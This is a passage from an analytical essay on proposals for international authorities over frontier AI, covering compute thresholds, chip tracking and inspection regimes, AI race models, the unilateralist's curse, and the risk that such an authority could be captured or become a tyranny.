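Belfield develops this idea in detail and leaves most decisions to national governments. Each government would require companies to notify it before any training run above a threshold. Belfield uses 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training, as the threshold, which is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The threshold would rise over time so that the rules would apply only to a handful of the largest systems.

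The rules would become stricter as AI became more capable. Companies that at first only had to notify the regulator could later have to assess risks, and then to get permission, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Companies would have to show that they could protect their models from theft. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors would check the reports. A regulator could also block the release of a finished model until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

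An International AI Agency would sit above these national regulators. Like the IAEA, it would have two jobs: promoting research and wider access to AI, and developing safeguards and monitoring whether countries complied. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and only later trying out data centre inspections.

The agency's strongest means of enforcement would be a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had approved their rules. The agency would judge governments rather than license companies, and the import ban would affect everyone in the country who needed those chips.

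Belfield thinks this could work because few companies can make the chips. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The design also relies on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need.

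The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a more powerful agency in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate the founding agreement. Whoever was responsible for a large AI computation would report its size to both a national agency and the international one. Eventually the hardware would send the figures directly to the international agency, so that a government could not easily withhold them. The agency and its member states would also agree on limits on computation, which would have the force of law in each state. A run above the limit would be illegal, whereas Belfield's scheme requires more scrutiny of a very large run but still lets a regulator allow it. States outside the agreement would have restricted access to advanced chips, while members could get technical help.

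### Capping training and tracking every chip

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty's members would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since written a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless developers first solve alignment. The draft proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which the researchers think could take decades.

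The proposed treaty would be open to all states, but it would be governed by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure. A technical body led by a director-general would do the daily work, and either Council member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

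The size of a training run would determine what the rules required:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP.** Anyone may train without approval.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.** The developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the data centre, must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** States must forbid the run, unless the technical body makes an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

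The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's extra scrutiny begins. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded it. The treaty could not recall models whose weights were already public, but it would forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. They chose a low numerical limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

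To enforce these limits, the treaty would give states 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. This threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do training that the treaty leaves mostly unrestricted, but going much further would be impractical.

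Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. But inspectors would have continuous access at first, and would monitor cameras, electricity use and network traffic to work out what the chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so one option is to fit cables that are too slow for training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft also provides for controls that would let the Council disable chips remotely.

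The technical body would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and approve every transfer, and the Council could limit how many chips the world made each year. Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, aren't sure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 is far below that, so enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers.

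Controlling chips would not be enough if training required less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

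The treaty would therefore also restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Each state would have to penalise researchers who broke the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked in the field, track where they were employed and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total. These powers are the most intrusive in any of the proposals because they restrict what individuals may study and publish, as well as what states and companies may build.

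If the Council suspected a secret project, it could order an inspection, up to twenty times a year in any one country, and the state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. To keep states outside the treaty from building superintelligence, members would treat them in a similar way and refuse to sell them AI chips.

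### One project with the right to build

The treaty would ban everyone from building the most advanced systems. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed allowing a single developer, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would support it jointly and make it the only place in the world where advanced AI could legally be developed.

The ban would need much the same machinery as the treaty. But the consortium would itself own the most powerful AI in the world, while the treaty's inspectors would guard against a technology that would not exist if the treaty succeeded.

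Belfield proposes a concentrated authority that is not global. The United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership with companies and carry out frontier training at a few sites with strict security. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects the cost of training to exclude all but the richest companies and states in any case. A training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, require tens of millions of chips, and consume as much electricity as a city of a million people.

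The project would be close to a monopoly among the allies, but China could keep building its own systems unless it later agreed to stop. There would be fewer competitors, but no one would have authority over all of them.

A cap could also lead to a joint project later. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift their restrictions only after creating an AI development project under global monitoring.

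The table places the proposals on the ladder of powers. A dash means that the power is not a central part of the proposal.

| Proposal | Advise | Set standards | Verify | License | Compel | Own and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call of September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Would "enable" it | – | – | – |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Yes | Yes | Checks national regulators | National regulators do this | Cuts off chip imports | – |
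| Aguirre's agency | Yes | Yes | Receives data from the hardware | Agrees legal limits with members | Members restrict chip exports | – |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Inspects chips, training and research | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, chip shutdowns, disruption of projects | – |
| US-led allied project | – | – | – | – | Controls access to chips | Yes, for the allies |
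| MAGIC | – | – | Needed for the ban | Members forbid all rivals | Needed for the ban | Yes, for the world |

A proposed authority can have a higher-ranked power without having all the lower-ranked ones. Belfield's agency could put heavy pressure on a state even though it would not license companies, and the allied project would own frontier AI but have no right to inspect Chinese data centres. The table also does not show who would control each power. Under the draft treaty, two governments would control most of them.

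### One training run under two designs

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, this would take about 23,000 H100s running for 100 days.

If Belfield's system were fully in place, the run might go like this:

1. The company notifies the Canadian regulator. It submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities and the company's security.
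2. Independent assessors review the case, and the regulator allows or forbids the run.
3. If the run goes ahead, auditors watch for undeclared work in the data centres. They might send mathematical challenges to chips at random. A chip that answers too late may be busy with a run that nobody has declared.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model. The regulator then lets the company release it, or asks for more tests and safeguards.
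5. If the company had started without notifying anyone, the regulator would halt the run. It could also punish the company and the data centre, and stop the company from collecting so many chips again.
6. If Canada ignored the violation, the International AI Agency could withdraw its approval of Canada's rules. Canada could then no longer import the most advanced chips.

The Canadian regulator makes every decision about the run itself. The international agency becomes important only if that regulator fails.

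Under the draft treaty, the case would go quite differently:

1. Before the company even has a plan, its chips are in a facility that the technical body knows about, and inspectors have access to them.
2. The run is 200 times above the limit, so Canada must forbid it. A good safety case would not help. The company could ask the technical body for an exception, but a new general-purpose model is what the treaty exists to prevent.
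3. If the company starts anyway, inspectors should notice the electricity use and the traffic between the chips. The chips would have to be off until inspectors could verify that the violation had ended.
4. The company might try to avoid monitoring by using small clusters elsewhere. One cluster of 16 H100s would need about 400 years for the run. If the company linked many of them, they would count as a single large cluster, which has to be in a monitored facility.
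5. If Canada protected the company, the United States and China could order an inspection within 24 hours. They could then impose sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt the project.

Canada would have no vote on the Council unless the two founders had admitted it. Even if the company cut its run to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse permission.

The company's location would also matter. An inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, using their own intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. China might therefore find out about an illegal American run, but it could not use the Council to send inspectors.

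### How the proposers answer the worry about power

The leaders who signed the September call say little about tyranny, probably because the institution they propose would have little power to abuse. They worry more about inequality between countries. They want oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access to AI, and they ask for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. The signatories in Paris declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

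Belfield defends the inspection agency mostly on the grounds that its work would be narrow. The rules would apply to five or ten of the world's largest companies, each able to manage only one or two frontier runs a year. The chip challenges would show auditors whether a chip was busy, but not what it was computing. Belfield defends the allied project by arguing that, if only giant projects can afford frontier training, one shared by several governments and companies could be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one that belongs to a single company or state. The MAGIC proposal similarly relies on joint support from its members, who would share the benefits.

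Scher and colleagues address the worry most directly, admitting that a government could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. Their main reply is that the present course is more dangerous. They expect that a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and that one to ten people might then control it, with few ways for anyone to stop them from making their power permanent. The treaty would prevent anyone, including its own officials, from having that technology.

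Scher and colleagues also describe limits on the authority. The technical body would centralise only what it had to, and two rival powers would hold vetoes over it. Inspectors could not remove data from a training facility. People who reported violations would have legal protection, and states would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues add that narrow mandates and transparency could reduce the danger of governments abusing their new powers over domestic companies and researchers. They also suggest that world leaders could keep the restrictions in place until they had dealt with the concentration of power that advanced AI might bring.

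## How a single authority could stop races and close loopholes

Proposals for strong authorities rest on the claim that states and companies acting separately will take more risks with AI than they would choose to take together. Either rivalry or honest error could make this true, since one mistaken regulator may be enough to let a dangerous system through. If neither effect is large, there is little reason to accept the dangers of a central power.

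### Why each state would permit too much

The argument from rivalry goes like this:

1. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would harm people far outside the country where a company built it.
2. Most of the profit and military advantage would stay with the company and its home state.
3. That state therefore compares the whole gain with only its own share of the expected harm.
4. It also fears that if it forbids the system, a rival will build one and take the lead.

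Conclusion: each state permits systems that all the states together would have forbidden.

Suppose there are ten equal states and, to use invented figures, a new AI system is worth 3 to the state that permits it but does expected harm of 1 to every state, including that one. Whatever the others do, each state is better off by 2 if it permits its own system. But if all ten do so, each gains 3, suffers expected harm of 10, and ends up 7 worse off than if all had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An authority that could bind all ten would remove the problem, because no state would have to refuse alone.

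The result depends on the figures. If each system did expected harm of 4 to its own state, no state would want one, and none would need an authority to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument. It presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is not in a state's own interest because the dangers are greater than advocates of racing suppose, the prize may be smaller, and racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

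*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters neither side. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it makes no difference when each side compares going first with going second.

A state gains very little safety by holding back if its rival will build the same dangerous system a month later. Even when restraint would make their state safer, officials may decide against it. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

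### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has a few simple rules:

- Each of *n* teams has some skill at building AI, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
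- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures hostility, and at *e* = 1 a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

A team can overtake the others by cutting corners when skill matters little to the outcome, but cutting corners seldom changes who wins when skill matters a lot.

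Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, and suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

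*s* = µ/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the formulas for this case and for two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
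| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk falls in every column when there are fewer teams or when they are less hostile. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. Only unskilled teams cut corners in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

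The model also shows why teams might welcome a common rule. When nobody knows who is ahead, requiring complete safety from everyone leaves each team's chance of winning unchanged and makes the winner's AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could leave the equilibrium by merging, building trust and making agreements, none of which requires a world regulator.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another, that only the first AI matters, and that a team willing to go slowly can always achieve complete safety. Under the last assumption, a single team with no rivals would run no risk. A real monopoly could still make mistakes, so the model is a poor guide to how safe one would be. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers either, so the directions of the effects in the table are more reliable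 than the percentages.

The finding about knowledge counts against inspections, because it implies that revealing each team's progress makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that secrecy increases the danger. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily, and the danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of that research. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. The two models differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond to the other. Real developers can do that too, which favours openness, at least when they are already showing some restraint.

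Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms sometimes restrain themselves without any government. Firms race when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, so an authority might do a lot of good just by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. But the firms in their model agree on how great the danger is, which real firms do not. The modeled firms also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they may not slow down until the danger is well above what the public would accept.

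*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. If only one company keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

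Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and tuned the model so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research. The figures are therefore not forecasts. They illustrate what a common rule might do if companies raced this hard, but they aren't evidence that companies do. The model also doesn't require a world authority for companies to slow down. In an idealised version where every company publishes its discoveries immediately, nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow to the coordinated pace.

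### One mistaken permit

One of several regulators could approve a dangerous system even if all of them cared only about the good of the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can act alone and each judges independently whether the act would do good. If the act would do harm, it takes only one member's misjudgment for it to happen, and such a misjudgment is more likely in a larger group.

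If each of *N* regulators independently has a probability *p* of wrongly permitting a dangerous system, the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With an error rate of 10 per cent, that chance is 27.1 per cent for three regulators and about 88 per cent for twenty. A single, equally careful authority would make the mistake 10 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that one permit is enough, which is plausible if a company turned down in one country can apply in another and the finished system can do harm everywhere. It also assumes that the regulators' errors are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed test, they would make the same errors, and the chance of a wrongly granted permit would stay at 10 per cent. In practice, regulators read the same research and use similar tests, so the true figure is probably between 10 and 27.1 per cent. The single authority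 also has to be competent, because three separate regulators would be safer if it were wrong more than 27.1 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws isn't enough when an act has worldwide effects, because the country with the most favorable view of the act is the most likely to allow it. They suggest that those who could act alone share their information, become more cautious about doing so, or accept a majority vote. But where each regulator has a veto, one mistaken refusal can block something good.

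Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that history seems to contain many people who acted against the judgment of their peers and turned out to be right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this its main point. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Another reason not to extrapolate from these cases to catastrophic risk is that the record leaves out the mistakes that matter most here, since nobody could look back on an act that had destroyed civilisation.

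### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the most general argument for a global authority. He begins by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics turned out not to allow this, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom thinks some future invention may be as dangerous as that bomb.

He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" for three reasons. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to reliably stop a small group from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition.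 By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or something about as bad.

General protection against catastrophe would need both very effective policing within states and strong global governance. Policing could stop an individual with an easily made weapon, but not two powers that each expect to win by striking first. A world body could forbid such a strike. Even a single danger could require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any state that failed to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, and other states would want some way to make it monitor them.

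Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates how far the policing might have to go. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. At 140 dollars per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system would take years to build, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious might act too late. The same goes for treaties, which can take decades to negotiate.

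He does not recommend building any of this. He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that a captured world government would be a "single point of failure" that might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His argument for central power is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, and he leaves it to others to weigh it against the dangers.

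Bostrom says the argument supports only the power to prevent civilisation-scale disasters, which a body with a narrow mandate could hold without being a full world state. But he adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would do just as well. Such a superpower would be close to the universal monarchy Kant feared.

An authority over frontier AI could mostly watch data centres instead of people, unless the most dangerous systems became cheap to build. If that happened, Bostrom's argument would apply most directly, but so would his worry about what the watchers might do.

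### Do rules sink to the lowest level?

Advocates of one authority often assume that companies will move to the country with the weakest rules and that other countries will weaken theirs in response. Evidence from older fields of regulation gives this some support, though less than the slogan "race to the bottom" suggests.

Tax is the best example for the pessimists. The average headline rate of corporate tax has fallen from around 40 per cent in 1980 to below 25 per cent, and companies have booked profits in havens where they do little business. Still, most large economies tax profits well above zero. In 2021 governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The agreement did not need a world tax office, because it lets other countries collect the missing tax when one country charges too little. But President Trump withdrew the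 United States on returning to office in 2025, and a former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, says the effort then unravelled, though many other countries have kept the minimum in their laws.

Shipowners can also choose the country whose rules apply to them. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest registries, mostly for owners based elsewhere. This choice once made it easy to avoid strict rules, and some small registries still attract substandard ships. But every ship has to enter a port, and since the 1980s groups of countries have shared inspections of foreign ships and detained dangerous ones. Ships registered in Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do well in these inspections. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States required new oil tankers using its ports to have double hulls, and the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar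 global rule two years later.

The Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to combat money laundering, cannot punish a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of them. This has led many governments to pass stricter laws. In its own assessments, the task force has found that governments are better at passing these laws than at making them work.

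Strict markets have spread their rules beyond their borders most successfully when those rules are product standards. The European Union required phones sold there to use a common charging port, and Apple changed its phones worldwide because making two versions would have been inconvenient. California's limits on car emissions spread to other American states for similar reasons.

A rule's strength depends largely on what triggers it. Companies can easily avoid a rule if they can register elsewhere and keep selling to the same customers, but moving abroad does not help if the rule applies to everything that enters a large market. The size of the market also matters. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that Britain's market is small enough for AI companies to leave, and that strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce the global risk. *The California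 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, says that action by American states has "national ripple effects", though this is more an assertion than a measured effect.

A jurisdiction with strict market rules has less power over frontier AI than over phones. It can ban the sale of a dangerous model, but it cannot easily stop a company from training one abroad and using it internally. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that companies often use their most capable systems themselves before releasing them, and that systems never meant for sale are largely outside formal regulation. A government developing AI for its armed forces may not care about access to foreign customers. These internal and military systems also matter most if the danger is a loss of control during development or a sudden military lead.

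Common rules don't remove every loophole either. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are national schemes where companies can test AI under official supervision. Based on how companies behave in other fields, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that they will look for the country with the easiest scheme, even though the same law applies in all of them. The paper does not count companies that have moved.

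### Competitive pressure since 2025

Plenty of evidence shows that people in government and industry think of AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to countries with little oversight. It also cites David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who said after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that Trump had been right to repeal his predecessor's order on AI. Sacks's reasoning, that the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would hamper its own, is almost word for word the fourth step of the argument from rivalry.

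But such statements are weak evidence about what would happen under stricter rules. A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to say that the rule will drive business abroad, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that safety rules slow companies down much.

Companies' behavior is more informative. Anthropic's early safety policy committed it to pause in some circumstances, but Mehta reports that a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. In September that year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Meanwhile the companies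 kept building more powerful systems. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, however hypocritical it looks, because they would be reluctant to slow down alone but willing to if everyone had to.

A less flattering explanation is that a common speed limit would help whoever was ahead when it began. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Both explanations can be true, and neither shows how much risk the race adds.

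On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in his model the race continues at the same speed. The companies may also hesitate to agree on more by themselves because, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), they fear that working together on safety could create legal risk under competition law. A government could resolve that problem within its own country, but it could not assure an American company about what a Chinese one would do.

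### One rule, many regulators

Even if races are as dangerous as the models suggest, a shared rule may be enough to prevent them, whoever enforces it. In banking, the Basel Committee sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national supervisors apply them. Mehta proposes a similar system for AI, in which national bodies would use a common format for reports and recognise one another's work. He doesn't think every country has to join. If the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction agreed on minimum standards, he thinks, companies would have much less to gain by moving.

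Countries' rules would not have to be identical. According to the IPS Journal article, the OECD's convention against bribery lets countries write different laws as long as the results are comparable. Countries approve their assessments of each other by consensus minus one, so a single objection cannot block a report.

An agreement among national regulators could also stop a race, because the race models don't require a single regulator. The teams modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* need to be confident that their rivals will take the same precautions, and honest national inspectors could give them that confidence. An agreement would also avoid giving one body command over everyone.

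Banking also shows where such an arrangement is weak. Banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing convenient assumptions when calculating their own risks, and the Basel Committee had to limit these reductions. Mehta admits that AI would be harder to supervise. There are no accounts for an auditor to check, capabilities can change within weeks, and no central bank could rescue the world after a system escaped control. His design also assumes that the main companies will comply, and it leaves rogue developers to other measures such as export controls. The IPS Journal article adds that the Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries, whereas few countries even have an AI ministry.

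The world can tolerate tax havens because they only cost other countries some revenue, but even one country that sheltered a reckless AI project might do irreversible damage. That country would also need the chips, electricity and engineers, which very few countries have. As long as frontier AI remains so expensive, an agreement among those few, with a ban on selling advanced chips to any country that stayed out, could therefore cover most of the danger without a world regulator.

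Three regulators who apply the same text can still judge the same model differently. If any one of them can approve it for the world, the chance of a mistaken permit could again be as high as 27.1 per cent. They could close this gap by agreeing that no permit counts until a majority has approved it. Their vote on permits would then bind everyone, as a single authority's decision would, even if all the inspectors still worked for national governments.

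## How a single authority could become a tyranny

An authority strong enough to stop a reckless AI developer could use that strength for other ends. Critics don't usually suppose that anyone would set up a world body in order to oppress people. They fear a sequence of events:

1. The body gains a power that nobody else has.
2. A state, a company, a faction or the body's own staff captures it.
3. Nobody outside can resist the captors.
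4. The captors make their rule permanent.

A lasting tyranny needs all four steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. With invented figures, if each step had a 30 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of all four would be under 1 per cent. But the steps probably aren't independent. A body with overwhelming power would be more tempting to capture, and whoever captured it would be harder to resist and to remove. If the last two steps each had an 80 per cent chance instead, the chance of all four would be nearly 6 per cent.

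### What would break the chain

Whether a global AI authority could begin to dominate others depends on what they can do as well as on its own powers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency know a great deal about the world's reactors, but they have little power over anyone because they cannot run a reactor or shut one down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its Council disable chips remotely. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on those chips, the Council would have power over almost everyone. A country could protect itself by keeping some chips out of the Council's reach, but a secret AI project would need the same kind of stockpile. A safeguard with fewer drawbacks would be to let the authority forbid new training runs without giving it any means of interrupting systems already in use.

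Capture is the step with the most historical evidence. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, persuaded the organisation's members to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, whom they had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Companies would have influence through hiring, because most people who understand frontier AI work for a few of them and an authority would have to recruit its experts there. Stead and Hobbs list corporate capture of governance bodies among the routes to extreme concentration in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

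A single authority is harder to capture if rival states each have a veto and do their own monitoring, because anyone trying to take it over would have to win over or deceive all of them. Under the draft treaty, for example, neither the United States nor China could easily take over the technical body while the other was watching. But the vetoes would not protect other countries if the two governments decided to share control.

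The captors in these cases came nowhere near ruling the world, mainly because the bodies they influenced had no forces of their own. Iraq stopped cooperating with the UN's inspectors in 1998. North Korea expelled the nuclear agency's inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. A state that can defy a captured authority can also defy an honest one, so making the third step impossible means accepting some risk that a dangerous project will go ahead.

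Even captors whom nobody can resist may not last. They die, quarrel or lose their conviction, and their successors may want something else.

### Caplan on rivals and successors

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could remove most of what has ended or softened totalitarian regimes in the past. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines how this happened in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became milder after their most ruthless leaders died and less committed people replaced them. On this account, a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders can find successors who believe in it.

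In an extract on Econlib (2005), he explains why this is difficult in a divided world. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by cutting them off from foreign influences. But it would then fall dangerously behind its freer rivals, so it has to let some of those influences in. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without putting itself at a military disadvantage.

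Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall during that time, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He concluded that people who want a world government to protect them from global catastrophes may be helping to bring about a worse catastrophe.

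He admitted that these figures are guesses, and they did not come from a model. They are consistent with each other, and they imply that he gave the world at most a 20 per cent chance of uniting, because he put the chance of lasting tyranny at 25 per cent in a united world and 5 per cent overall.

Caplan's 25 per cent, though, includes cases in which a totalitarian state unites the world by conquest, so that the tyranny causes the unity instead of resulting from it. The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent therefore can't all be attributed to uniting the world. The risk should be lower for a union that countries joined by consent, but Caplan didn't estimate it.

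The historical evidence is also thin, since only a few totalitarian regimes have existed. North Korea has lasted since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, despite falling behind a far richer South Korea in almost everything. Its nuclear weapons have made it very dangerous to attack. Rivals therefore don't reliably bring down such a regime, though they may help confine it to one country. Caplan thought the number of countries mattered enormously, but we can't determine from his figures whether it matters by a factor of 250 or five.

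### Somin on having nowhere to go

Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours open borders, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that nobody could escape an oppressive world government by moving to another country. In his view, this loss would matter because people have a much better reason to learn about a government when deciding whether to live under it than when voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most voters reasonably spend little time learning about politics, but a decision to move will certainly affect the person's own life. Somin concedes that a world government might open borders between its regions and so give people more places to live. But he points out that many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, and that countries can agree to admit more migrants without uniting.

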